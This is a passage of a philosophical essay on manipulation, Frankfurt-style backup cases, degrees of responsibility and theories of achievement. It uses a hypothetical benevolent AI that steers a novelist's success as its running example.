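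A defender of Pereboom can reply that people often settle an open question by looking at a clear case, and that Case 1 is such a case. McKenna also has to accept that a man can deserve blame for a murder that scientists caused by manipulating his brain. Many compatibilists cannot accept this.

If the hard-line reply is right, the novelist can deserve credit for the finished book even if the AI strengthened her taste for popular stories before she wrote it. It wouldn't follow that she steered her own life. McKenna defends the claim that a planned agent can be responsible for what he does, while Yudkowsky complains that someone else has already decided how things will turn out. Both could be right, since a novelist might deserve praise for her book and still resent that the AI had decided the outcome in advance.

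Other compatibilists give a soft-line reply, which identifies a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism. John Martin Fischer finds one between the first two cases. As Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible in Case 2, where the scientists act only at the start of his life, much as Leibniz's God determines everything from the beginning. Fischer doesn't hold Plum responsible in Case 1, because the scientists interfere directly and immediately, so the process that leads to Plum's decision isn't his own. This reasoning would count against an AI that directly changed the novelist's desires, but probably not against one that arranged for a letter. To object to the second AI, a compatibilist needs a difference that concerns the planner's aim.

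### Which cause would have held steady?

The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for that difference in the theory of causation. They start from the interventionist view that one thing causes another if changing the first, without interfering in any other way, would change the second. Some causes, unlike others, keep having the same effect when circumstances change. They borrow an example from the psychologist William James. Iron filings moving towards a magnet stop if something blocks their path, but Romeo finds a way round a wall that stands between him and Juliet. The link between Romeo's wish to reach Juliet and his reaching her is therefore more stable than the link between the filings' starting position and their reaching the magnet.

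Deery and Nahmias hold that the source of an action is the earlier cause with the most stable relation to it. They compare two men who each steal a wallet in a deterministic world. Diana designed Manny to steal it, but nobody designed Danny. The distant past helped to cause Danny's theft, but if a few later events had gone differently, it would probably have led to something else. His own decision has a more stable relation to the theft, because he would still have taken the wallet if it had been in another pocket. Danny is therefore the source of what he did.

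Manny's decision is just as stable as Danny's, but Diana's is more stable. If the circumstances had been different, she would have made a different egg to suit them, and Manny would still have stolen the wallet. She is therefore the source of his theft, and the second premise of the manipulation argument is false. Deery and Nahmias think it is enough that Manny has less freedom than Danny, or a lesser kind, and they don't insist that he has none.

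They also distinguish a planner who acts once and leaves from one who stays to correct whatever goes wrong. Diana leaves, so her plan is stable because she would have acted differently at the start if the facts had been different. An AI that watches over the novelist could plan ahead in this way and also make corrections later. If her teacher had died, it would have found an old friend to write the letter instead. If the letter had failed to move her, it might have found her a cheaper flat or a more patient editor. Her decision to carry on was fragile, since she would have given up in March without the letter, but the AI's aim of getting the novel finished would have survived all of these changes.

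This explains what the letter might take from her, which counterfactual dependence alone could not explain. The novel depends on her choice, but by Deery and Nahmias's test, the AI is the source of its completion. A flat gift would be different if the AI had chosen it without forecasting her life. She might then have written the novel or spent three years gardening, and the AI would have done nothing to bring her back to her desk. The same is true of better rules for everyone. A top-up policy makes the AI the source of a man's having at least a million dollars, but not of anything he earns beyond that.

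The answer also depends on how much of the result the AI has specified. If it wants her to finish the novel but doesn't care what she writes, it may be the source of the novel's completion, while she is the source of the story and its unhappy ending. If she had preferred a happy ending, the book would have had one. An AI with a detailed plan for the book would be the source of much more of it.

The test has some awkward results. A swimming teacher who tries one method after another until a frightened child can swim has an aim much more stable than the child's wish to learn, but few people would say that she had reduced the child's freedom. Stability can also mean more than one thing. Diana's decision secures the theft in a wide range of circumstances, but Manny's decision controls when and how he steals, and from whom. A person could reasonably ask why covering more circumstances should count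 for more than finer control.

Pereboom also replies by changing his cases so that a machine or force field comes into being by chance and does to Plum's brain what the scientists did. Deery and Nahmias accept that the stable relation disappears without a planner who would have adjusted to a change in circumstances, so by their test the machine isn't the source of the murder. But anyone who thinks Plum is innocent when scientists manipulate him may well think the same when a machine does. If so, part of what troubles us in Case 1 is the interference with his brain, whether or not anyone intended it.

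In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias also argue, independently of this test, that determinism doesn't make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. If they are right, Diana could not plan Ernie's life in such a world in the way the zygote argument requires. This argument is less helpful against a superintelligence, which can make up for imperfect forecasts by staying to correct its mistakes.

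### How people judge someone who acted as a planner intended

Manipulation arguments start from a reaction to a story, and psychologists can test whether people have that reaction and what causes it. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), gave 78 American adults one of two versions of a story about a food shortage. In both, a government destroys farm machinery and food stores, and hungry workers, who know nothing about any plan, hear on the government news channel that a nearby village has plenty. They raid the village and kill innocent people. In one version, the government causes the shortage on purpose so that the workers will attack, and in the other it causes the shortage by mistake.

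People blamed the workers less if the government had planned the raid. Their average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 4.35 in that version and 5.32 in the other. In a second study, with 334 people, the government always planned a raid, but in one version the workers attacked a different village from the one it intended. Blame averaged 3.89 if they attacked the intended village and 4.27 if they attacked the other one. This difference is small, but striking because the workers attacked a village in both versions.

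In the second study, people blamed the government almost equally in both versions, and blame for the workers still fell, so the drop probably doesn't come from the government taking a larger share. Another possibility is that people imagine a worse famine if the government caused it on purpose. Phillips and Shaw tested this in a study of 300 people with four different stories. If the planner had intended the act, people agreed more strongly that the planner had made the others do it (5.27 against 3.51), but no more strongly that the situation had caused it. Phillips and Shaw conclude that people see the planner as controlling the others from a distance. Their evidence is partly the correlation between people's answers about cause and blame, which can't fully establish which judgement leads to the other.

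These stories do not separate intention from foresight, a weakness that matters for an AI that foresees what people will do. The government that plans the raid also knows that it will happen, while the government that causes the shortage by mistake does not. In the second study, likewise, the government knew about the raid on the intended village but not about the raid on the other one. The lower blame could therefore be a response to the government's foresight, its intention, or both.

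*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments that separated being steered by an agent from being determined by physics. Each experiment had 480 participants in the United States, and each person read one version of one of six stories. In every story, a first agent or object leads a second one to act, and the act kills somebody. In one, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill, and he knocks over a table on purpose, killing a man. In the version with the least planning, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee by accident.

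People rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the second agent caused the death, exercised free will, was morally responsible and deserved blame. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. From one experiment to the next, they gave the first agent one more feature of a full manipulator. The table shows the second agent's average rating with and without each feature.

| What changes about the first agent | Rating without the change | Rating with it | Reliable difference? |
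|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who controls the second person's mind replaces an animal, object or robot | 5.74 | 3.52 | Yes |
| A human replaces a non-human, and both act by accident | 2.77 | 2.75 | No |
| Acts on purpose, but foresees nothing | 3.96 | 3.63 | No |
| Foresees what the second person will do | 3.92 | 4.20 | No |
| Intends what the second person does | 5.83 | 5.47 | Yes |
| Also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 | Yes |
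| Controls the second person's mind instead of changing his surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 | Yes |

Readers can compare the two ratings within a row, but not ratings from different rows, because the second person also differs between rows. In the second row, for example, he only jumps up by accident.

Foresight made no reliable difference to the ratings. This fits the claim that an AI doesn't take away someone's agency just by knowing what she will do. Murray and Lombrozo also cite a study by Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, who found that people distinguish perfect prediction from manipulation. Intention lowered the ratings slightly. When a planner intentionally brought about the killing by changing the killer's surroundings, people still rated the killer above 4, the midpoint of the scale. His rating fell below the midpoint only when the planner controlled his mind, which Murray and Lombrozo call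 "bypassing" his normal reasoning and desires.

They use this result against manipulation arguments. If the manipulation in the first premise involves bypassing, most people accept that it removes responsibility, but determinism doesn't involve bypassing, so the second premise is false. If the manipulation doesn't involve bypassing, people still hold the manipulated person responsible, so the first premise is doubtful. They also describe Adam Feltz's study of Pereboom's own four cases, which points the same way. People gave different ratings in all four cases, but judged Plum not responsible only when he was directly manipulated. Feltz also found that a brain tumour with the same effects reduced Plum's responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did, so people care whether someone intended the act.

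Murray and Lombrozo explain their results much as Deery and Nahmias explain Manny. An agent who intends a result would have found another way to reach it, so the result depends more firmly on that agent and less on everyone else. But the ratings only partly fit Deery and Nahmias's test. A planner who will adjust to any change could be equally persistent whether he works on someone's surroundings or on his mind, yet people's ratings fell much further if he worked on the mind. In three of the experiments, people also held the first agent less responsible if the second intended the death, although the second agent acts later and can't have influenced the first. Part of the apparent effect of manipulation may therefore occur whenever two people want the same result. The first agent's part reduced the second's responsibility significantly more than the second's part reduced the first's only in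 the two experiments with mind control.

If these results apply to the novelist, people would see a large difference between an AI that changed her desires and one that arranged for a letter. If the AI arranged the letter, they would probably still hold her responsible for finishing the book, though a little less than if the teacher had written unprompted. But this is a large extrapolation, because every participant was judging a stranger and nearly every story Phillips and Shaw or Murray and Lombrozo describe ends in a killing. Murray and Lombrozo also excluded between 20% and 30% of the participants in each experiment, mostly for failing a comprehension question or for sharing an internet address with an earlier participant.

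Judgements like these are good evidence about whether a supposedly obvious premise is obvious. If Pereboom needs people to agree that Plum is innocent in Case 1, it matters whether they do, and which details of the story persuade them. These judgements are much weaker evidence about whether Plum really is innocent. Pereboom already expects people to hold the ordinary Plum responsible, and his argument is meant to change their minds, so showing that they still hold him responsible doesn't refute it. Deery and Nahmias also say that the reactions that count are those of well-informed readers who are undecided about determinism, and people who answer a short online survey may be neither informed nor undecided.

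The surveys are also about responsibility, which isn't quite what Yudkowsky wants to keep. A person could read about the letter, give the novelist full credit for finishing her book, and still not want an AI to arrange such a letter for her.

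## Does a guarantee take anything away if it is never used?

In the novelist's story so far, the AI has always done something, even if it only put an old teacher in touch with her. In the next case, it guarantees her 10,000 readers but never has to act. It plans to wait until the book has been out for two years, count the readers, and recruit enough people to make up any shortfall. She writes a good book, 12,000 people read it after hearing about it from friends, and the AI recruits nobody. This AI is a backup, meaning an agent or device that secures a result if the person fails to and otherwise does nothing.

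Whatever she had written, she could not have had fewer than 10,000 readers, which suggests that having a readership was never up to her. But without the AI, she would have written the same book and the same people would have read it, which suggests that her readership was entirely her own doing.

### Frankfurt's case against an old principle

Many philosophers have held that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes this as a standard assumption of Greek, medieval and early modern thought, although the Stoics, Augustine and Hobbes were among those who rejected it. Everyday excuses support the principle. If a bully forces Kurt to steal someone's lunch, we don't blame Kurt, apparently because he had no alternative. If the principle also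 holds for results, the novelist isn't responsible for having at least 10,000 readers, because the guarantee, though unused, made that result unavoidable.

Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false. The bully both makes the theft unavoidable and causes it. To separate the two, Frankfurt describes three men who each decide to do something and then receive a terrible threat demanding that they do exactly that. The first is so stubborn that he would have ignored any threat, so he still had alternatives. The second panics, forgets his decision and obeys out of terror, so he isn't responsible for the act. The third would have given in if necessary, but he acts only on his original decision. He seems fully responsible, although the threat would have defeated any other decision.

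An opponent can object that the third man could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore gives a stronger example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal himself. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will step in only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against the act. He would then use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's brain, whichever the reader thinks would leave Jones no alternative. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

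Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, and that it would be unreasonable to withhold any praise he would normally deserve. Black's readiness to intervene doesn't help explain why Jones acted. Under Frankfurt's replacement principle, a person is excused only if he acted solely because he could not have done otherwise, which is true of Kurt but not of Jones. Frankfurt adds that a machine or natural forces could take Black's place. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the backup's motives, and it applies equally to a benevolent AI.

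None of this proves that people are responsible in a deterministic world, because Black contributes nothing to what Jones does, while in a deterministic world earlier causes produce the act. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), John Martin Fischer argued that even someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can accept that Frankfurt has separated responsibility from control. An unused guarantee also doesn't count as the source of an action under Deery and Nahmias's test, which looks for the most stable of the action's causes. An AI that never acted isn't one of the causes of the novelist's success.

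### Does a small alternative remain?

One reply to Frankfurt is that Jones did have an alternative. He could have failed to decide *on his own*, in which case Black would have had to force him. Fischer named such options "flickers of freedom". Robinson writes in *Self-Inflicted Frankfurt-Style Cases and Flickers of Freedom* (2023) that the most popular version of this reply holds Jones directly responsible for making the decision on his own, which he could have avoided. Some of its supporters think he is responsible for nothing else. Robinson allows that Jones can also be responsible for the decision itself, but only because he is responsible for making it on his own.

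Frankfurt's defenders mostly accept that the flicker exists, at least if determinism is false, but deny that it is "robust", meaning significant enough to help explain why Jones is responsible. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, asks how Jones could gain control from the mere possibility of an event that is accidental from his point of view. If only a twitch in Jones's face could have been different before Black stepped in, that possibility hardly seems to explain why he is responsible. Robinson and his allies answer that Jones's alternative is not making the decision on his own, and that this is significant enough.

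The novelist had a much larger alternative than a twitch. She could have written a dull book, and the AI would then have had to find readers for her. It was up to her whether people came because of the book or because the AI recruited them. So even a philosopher who keeps the old principle can give her credit for finding 10,000 readers unaided, but may refuse her credit for the mere fact that she has them.

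It seems not to matter whether the novelist asked for the guarantee herself. Robinson discusses Stockdale's case of Gary, a forgetful man who starts a process in his own brain that will make him decide to take his wife to dinner on their anniversary, unless he decides to by ordinary deliberation. He forgets the process, remembers the anniversary, and decides without its help. Stockdale argues that Gary would have decided on his own either way, because he set up the process himself, so not even the flicker of an alternative remains. Robinson rejects this view of acting on one's own as implausible. The novelist's case supports him. If she had asked for the guarantee and the AI had then recruited 10,000 readers, she would have got what she asked for, but she would not have won those readers by writing.

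### How does the backup know when to act?

The other main reply concerns how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. This leads to a dilemma that Robinson attributes to Kane, Widerker and Ginet. If the twitch, or whatever it indicates, determines the decision, people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the twitch is only a reliable indicator, Jones could still have decided differently after it, so he had an alternative.

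Alfred Mele and David Robb responded with a case that doesn't rely on a sign of what the agent will decide. Black starts a process in Bob's brain that will make Bob decide, at a set moment, to steal a car, unless Bob decides at that same moment to steal it on his own. The process never interacts with Bob's deliberation, and Bob happens to decide on his own. Other philosophers have since offered further cases. Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, rejects one by Widerker and two by Pereboom.

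How much the dilemma matters here depends on what the AI guarantees. If it guarantees that the novelist will *decide* to finish her book, it has the same problem as Black, because it must foresee her decision. That foresight is the most disputed part of Frankfurt's example. If the AI guarantees that she will have readers, it can wait and count them without knowing anything about her decisions. An AI that guarantees a result needs a forecast only when there would be no time to repair a failure, as when a surgeon's hand is about to slip.

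### Results that nobody could have prevented

Frankfurt wrote about acts, but the AI guarantees the novelist a result. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen held that a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if she could have prevented it. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, reject this view with two cases that look alike at first.

In "Assassin", Sam decides for his own reasons to kill the mayor. His friend Jack has secretly installed a device in Sam's brain that would make him do it if he wavered. Sam doesn't waver, so Jack never uses the device. In "Missile", Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't keep it from hitting the city, but she deflects it towards a less populous district. Neither Sam nor Joan could have prevented the result. Yet Sam seems responsible for the fact that somebody killed the mayor, while Joan seems responsible only for which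 part of the city the missile hit.

Fischer and Ravizza explain the difference with a test that has two stages:

- The kind of deliberation that led to the act must be able to respond to reasons, so that in some possible situation the person would have had a reason to act differently and would have done so.
- If she had acted differently, and nothing that actually stayed idle had started up, the result would not have followed by the same kind of process.

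Sam passes. If he had not fired and Jack's device had stayed idle, the mayor would have lived. Joan fails at the second stage, because the missile is already in the air and will hit Washington whatever she does. (Fischer and Ravizza also require that a person doesn't bring about the result solely because she believes she can't prevent it.)

By this test, the novelist is responsible for having at least 10,000 readers, because if she had written nothing and the AI had recruited nobody, she would have had none. The result changes if the AI acts first. Suppose it has already persuaded 10,000 people to read whichever draft is on her website on the first of January, and in December she replaces a weak draft with a better one. She is then responsible for what they read, but not for how many people read it. She was guaranteed at least 10,000 readers in both cases, but in the second the AI had already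 recruited them.

The test's weak point is the instruction to leave idle backups idle. Anyone who thinks the backup matters will see this as assuming the answer. The best defence is Frankfurt's argument that something that stayed idle doesn't help to explain what happened. But it isn't always clear what counts as idle, and Fischer and Ravizza admit that their idea of a "triggering event", which starts a chain of causes leading to the result, has unclear boundaries. For example, an AI might load 10,000 invitations into a program on publication day, to be sent two years later unless the book has found its readers by then. The program is running from the start, like a missile in flight, but the book finds its readers and no invitation goes out. That seems closer to Jack's device than to the missile, though a reasonable person could disagree.

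Fischer calls what Sam and the novelist keep "guidance control" and what they lose "regulative control". His example is a driver who steers her car to the right in the normal way. She doesn't know that the steering is faulty and that the car would have gone right even if she had tried to turn left. She guides the car, but she has no power to make it go anywhere else. John Locke gave a similar example of a man who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Fischer thinks moral responsibility requires guidance control, not regulative control.

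The novelist guided her book to its readers, and she lacked regulative control only over whether it would have at least 10,000 of them. She still had regulative control over whether she wrote the book, what it was about, and whether it would find 12,000 readers or only the guaranteed 10,000.

Idle backups may matter more when a person doesn't act. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* discusses "Shark", in which John sees a child struggling in the sea and doesn't try to help, unaware that sharks would have eaten him on the way. He may well be to blame for not trying, but he isn't responsible for failing to save the child, because he could not have done so. The sharks never touched him, yet they seem to make a difference that Jack's device does not. If we applied the test for results to John unchanged, it would count against him, since the child might have lived if he had swum out and the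 sharks had stayed away.

This puzzle bears on any AI that protects people from one another. Suppose a man in a rage thinks of burning his rival's only manuscript but decides against it, and an AI would have put out the match if he had tried. If John is not responsible for failing to save the child, then by the same reasoning this man deserves credit for not trying to burn the manuscript, but not for the fact that he didn't burn it. Much of ordinary decency consists of not harming people, and if an AI were watchful enough, the same argument could be made about all of it.

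### Counting the changes

The discussion so far has treated responsibility for a result as all or nothing. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, complains that philosophers have done too little work on partial responsibility for outcomes. Fischer and Ravizza discuss two assassins, Charlie and Betty, who shoot a president at the same moment, when either bullet would have been enough to kill. Fischer and Ravizza think each assassin is at least partly responsible, but they don't measure how much. *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences* argues that Fischer and Ravizza's theory can't handle even ordinary results that several people produce together.

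The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of changes to the facts that would make the result depend on the person. If she isn't a cause of the result, her degree is 0.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six could have reversed the result by voting the other way. No other change is needed, so k is 0 and each one's degree is 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single voter could have reversed the result. Five others would first have to switch sides, making it six to five, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. For Charlie and Betty, k is 1, because the president's death would depend on Charlie's shot if Betty had not fired, so each has a degree of 1/2.

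An unused backup makes responsibility harder to measure. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In their introduction, they give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 because the bottle's breaking would depend on her throw only if Billy had not thrown.

Chockler and Halpern's formal definition can give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1. It counts something as a change only if we set it to a value it didn't actually have. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so keeping it that way is not a change. So we can suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, that Billy does, and that his rock still doesn't hit. The bottle survives, k is 0, and Suzy's degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern point out that this combination may be unreasonable if Billy never misses. If we rule it out,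 we have to suppose that Billy didn't throw, which is one change, and Suzy's degree is 1/2 again. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) likewise makes her degree depend on which combinations are allowed.

The same calculation works for the novelist. Her book attracts enough readers, so the AI recruits nobody, though the guarantee is in force. If we can suppose that she writes a dull book and the AI still recruits nobody, nothing else has to change and her degree is 1. If the AI never breaks a guarantee, we also have to suppose that it never gave one. That is one change, so her degree is 1/2.

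| Person and result | Changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility | Could she alone have prevented the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter for the winner, 6–5 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Voter for the winner, 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | No |
| One of two assassins who fire together | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Novelist, if we may suppose the AI fails to act | 0 | 1 | No |
| Novelist, if the AI never fails | 1 | 1/2 | No |

For the novelist, the last column shows policy-level dependence. The AI would have recruited more people if her book had been worse, so at that level her having at least 10,000 readers doesn't depend on her writing. The degree of responsibility is never zero, because its calculation also includes situations in which the AI does not respond. A voter in a 6–5 election and a novelist with a fallible backup can both score 1, though only the voter could have changed the outcome.

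For a superintelligence, 1/2 is probably the better figure, since it would be strange for it to overlook a shortfall. Oddly, the novelist's score then falls from 1 to 1/2 because the AI is more reliable, although the AI does nothing in either case. The AI doesn't get the other half. Its guarantee was not a cause of her readership, so it scores 0, like Billy. The scores aren't shares of a fixed total, since six people each score 1 in the 6–5 election. The novelist scores 1/2 because the result could have come about another way.

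Chockler and Halpern's definition of responsibility ignores people's intentions and the alternatives they had, so they say it does not measure moral responsibility. They also define a "degree of blame", which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations she thinks possible before she acts. If exactly one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and none of them knows which, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A novelist who is confident that her book will find its readers, but thinks there is an even chance that an infallible AI has guaranteed them, would get (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. If she had never heard of such guarantees, she would get 1, even if one were in force.

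Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers could also use their measure of responsibility. A system tolerates faults well if no single component has a high degree of responsibility for its working, because then no single failure can stop it. A benevolent AI has the same reason to give the novelist a backup, so that she will still have her readers if she falls ill or loses heart. But the backup protects her by making the result depend less on her effort, and she may have wanted it to depend on her.

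A guarantee can therefore remove her control over whether a result happens without removing her responsibility for it. Her responsibility depends mainly on how the readers came to her, which an AI that does nothing can't change unless knowing about the guarantee changed how she writes. But she loses control as soon as the guarantee is in force, because the result would then happen even if she wrote something else. She may be glad that she can no longer fail, but if she wanted to take a real risk with her book, she has lost something she cared about, even though the AI never intervened. The AI could restore that risk by letting her cancel the guarantee before she publishes.

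## When is a result still a person's own achievement?

A person can be responsible for a result without having achieved anything. If the novelist leaves a tap running and floods the flat below, she is responsible for the damage, but it isn't an achievement. So although she seems responsible for having 10,000 readers when the AI's guarantee goes unused, it doesn't follow that having them is her achievement. Philosophers disagree about whether achievement takes effort, skill or both, and the answer affects how she can be helped if a result is still to be her achievement.

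### A difficult process and a competent cause

In *Featured Philosop-her*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016) summarises the account from her book *Achievement*. An achievement consists of a process and the product it leads to. For the novelist, the process is writing, and the product may be the finished book or the readers it wins. An acorn's growth into an oak also has a process and a product, so Bradford adds that the process must be difficult and must competently cause the product.

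An achievement's product doesn't have to be worth anything. Being on top of Mount Everest has no value in itself, and a helicopter passenger reaches the same place as a climber. Only the climber has achieved something, and Bradford concludes that difficulty makes the difference. Difficulty varies from person to person, so a man with one arm may achieve something by tying his shoelaces. According to von Kriegstein's *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016), Bradford measures difficulty by effort alone. Talking in one's native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead for a couple of minutes is simple but difficult. She counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise a trivial task could be more difficult than a gruelling one if it lasted long enough.

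The competence condition excludes flukes. *The intrinsic value of achievements* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) gives the example of a lottery winner, whose buying a ticket led to her wealth but who was only lucky. Bradford rejects excluding luck by requiring a process that would reliably lead to the product, because luck played a part in the development of penicillin, and a runner can beat many excellent rivals without having been likely to win. So the novelist's book can be an achievement even if the odds were against it, as plenty of good novels never find readers.

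The account requires understanding rather than reliability. Roughly, as von Kriegstein explains it, a person causes a product competently if she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions cause it. Beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more, and building a robot competently requires more justified true beliefs than tying a shoe does.

Bradford then explains why difficulty could be good even though it is unpleasant. She is a perfectionist, which in philosophy means someone who thinks it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities. Competent work exercises reason, and difficult work exercises the will. As evidence that people value difficulty for its own sake, she points to hobbies such as baking bread, which people do in their leisure time even when they could easily buy better bread. This evidence is suggestive, though home bakers may want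 the smell or the company rather than the difficulty.

### Does an achievement have to be difficult?

*Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) recounts Bradford's example of Smith and Jones, who write equally good novels. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health, and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks that Jones's novel is the greater achievement. If she is right, a benevolent AI that spared Jones his misfortunes would have made his achievement smaller. This doesn't commit her to leaving him in misery, because she says that other things are often more important than difficulty.

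Hirji finds it hard to believe that effort measures achievement, and adapts a story from Virginia Woolf to show why. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William goes to school, then to the London theatre, and writes classics. Judith does housework, marries against her will, and scribbles middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If effort measures achievement, Judith's hardships increase her achievement, and with fewer of them she would have written much better poetry but achieved less. Hirji thinks this is backwards, because the tragedy of Judith's life seems to be that it kept her from achieving what she could have.

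A defender of the effort view can reply that William's poems are greater as literature, while Judith's are more impressive given what she had to overcome. So Hirji changes the example to make their efforts equal. William spends his effort revising poems, while Judith spends much of hers finding an hour to write and convincing herself that she is entitled to it. His difficulty is intrinsic to writing and much of hers is extrinsic, but adding up effort doesn't distinguish the two. In Hirji's account, an achievement is a competently caused product of a process that tests the limit of one of a person's perfectionist capacities. Creativity is such a capacity, so the quality of the poems matters too.

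Others object that great achievements can be easy for the people who are best at them. Von Kriegstein observes that if effort is the measure, the swimmer Michael Phelps achieved no more by winning Olympic gold than a third-grader who tried equally hard to swim a mile. In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brett Karlan imagines a virtuoso violinist who comes into existence by chance in a swamp and plays a very hard Paganini concerto three seconds later. Karlan counts the performance as a real achievement, though the violinist has never struggled with anything. Phelps is the better example, because it is hard to know whether we are crediting a three-second-old violinist with an achievement or just admiring the music.

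These objections count more against measuring an achievement by effort than against measuring it by difficulty in a looser sense. Almost no one else could have swum Phelps's race or played the Paganini. An achievement may have to demand a lot of ability, whether or not it took the person much effort. If so, the AI could make the novelist's life far more comfortable without making her book less of an achievement, provided it left the writing to her.

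### Success that comes from skill

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), the philosopher Ernest Sosa assesses an archer's shot without considering its difficulty. He asks whether it hit the target, whether she shot skilfully, and whether it hit *because* she shot skilfully. He calls a shot that meets all three conditions "apt". Suppose she shoots skilfully, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back onto the target. The shot isn't apt, because the hit was due to the wind.

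Sosa's main interest is knowledge, which he thinks is apt belief. Tying one's shoes can also be apt, so aptness alone is too common to be what people usually mean by an achievement. But it gives a clear test of whether a success belongs to someone.

Bradford objects to treating knowledge as an achievement. In her account, achievement requires competence and competence requires knowledge, so knowledge would require itself. Von Kriegstein also notes that if achievement is supposed to explain how knowledge excludes luck, knowledge can't explain how achievement excludes it. Sosa can avoid the circle because he defines competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries in suitable conditions, which an archer can have without being able to say how she does it. Karlan also prefers this definition. It suits the novelist, who may be excellent at writing dialogue while holding mistaken theories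 about it.

When someone like the novelist has had help, Bradford's idea of competence raises the question of how well she understood what she was doing, while Sosa's raises the question of whether her skill explains why it worked.

### A public that fits the book

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard's *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012) describes a man called Temp, who checks the temperature of a room by looking at a thermometer. He has no reason to distrust it, but it is broken and its readings fluctuate at random. A helper hidden in the room controls the thermostat and makes the room match the reading each time Temp looks. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are therefore always true.

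Yet Temp doesn't seem to know the temperature, even though the helper ensures that he can't go wrong. Pritchard says that his beliefs have the wrong "direction of fit" with the facts, because the helper changes the room to match Temp's beliefs, whereas a person ordinarily fits his beliefs to the room. Temp's success is due to the helper's ability, not his own.

An AI could do the same for the novelist. Suppose she feels sure that readers want gloomy family sagas about canals, but her sense of what they want is no better than guesswork. The AI learns of her plan before she has written a chapter, and spends two years changing the public's taste through the books it recommends and the old films it revives. When her saga comes out, 100,000 people are longing for something like it. If she had planned a comedy, the AI would have made them long for that instead.

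The AI never tells anyone about her book, and her readers choose it freely and enjoy what is in it. She has still written a saga, and if it is a good one, that is her achievement under either account, just as the man whose income the AI tops up to a million dollars has really earned his $999,750. But she didn't achieve the match between the book and the public. By Sosa's test, it came from the AI's skill. By Bradford's, she lacked competence in winning readers, because she thought she had understood the public and was wrong about the most important step. (Whether it is bad for her to be wrong about this is a separate matter.)

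But direction of fit can't be the whole explanation. Wordsworth thought that a great and original author has to create the taste by which people will enjoy him. If readers who had never cared about canals came to love them because of the novelist's book, the public would again have changed to fit the book, but she would have caused the change. Whether the success is her own achievement depends mainly on whose ability brought about the fit.

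The two accounts give different verdicts if the AI tells her what it is doing. She then understands exactly how she will get her readers, so she seems to meet Bradford's competence condition, and she also works hard on the book. Yet her readership seems more like reaching the summit by helicopter than like a difficult and competent success. Someone who did press-ups in the helicopter all the way up would have made an effort and would know how she reached the summit, but the press-ups didn't get her there. A defender of Bradford's account should therefore say that the effort must help cause the product. The novelist's care did not win her readers if a careless saga would have won the same ones.

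The case changes again if the AI creates the demand but leaves readers free to choose among the books. Forty writers publish canal sagas that year, thirty-nine fail, and hers succeeds because it is the best. The AI made readers want canal sagas, but they chose hers because of her skill. We routinely credit people in this position, since most successful writers owe something to a fashion they didn't start.

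### A teacher, an editor and a removed obstacle

Much ordinary help takes nothing away from an achievement, and some of it is a condition of achieving anything. Applying the two accounts to several ways in which an AI might help the novelist gives roughly these results:

| What the AI does | Credit on Bradford's account | Credit on Sosa's account |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches her to construct a plot before she starts | The book is hers, but it is a smaller achievement if writing it now takes less effort | The book is hers, because the skill now belongs to her |
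| Suggests cuts, and she decides which to make | The book is hers, and the cuts are too if she sees why they work | She and the AI share the credit for the cuts |
| Makes cuts that she accepts without understanding them | She gets credit only for the parts she understands | The improvement is due to the AI's skill |
| Frees her from a second job | The book is hers, but it is a smaller achievement if her total effort falls | The book is hers, because the AI changed only the conditions she works in |
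| Changes the public to suit the book | The book is hers and the readership is not | The book is hers and the readership is not |

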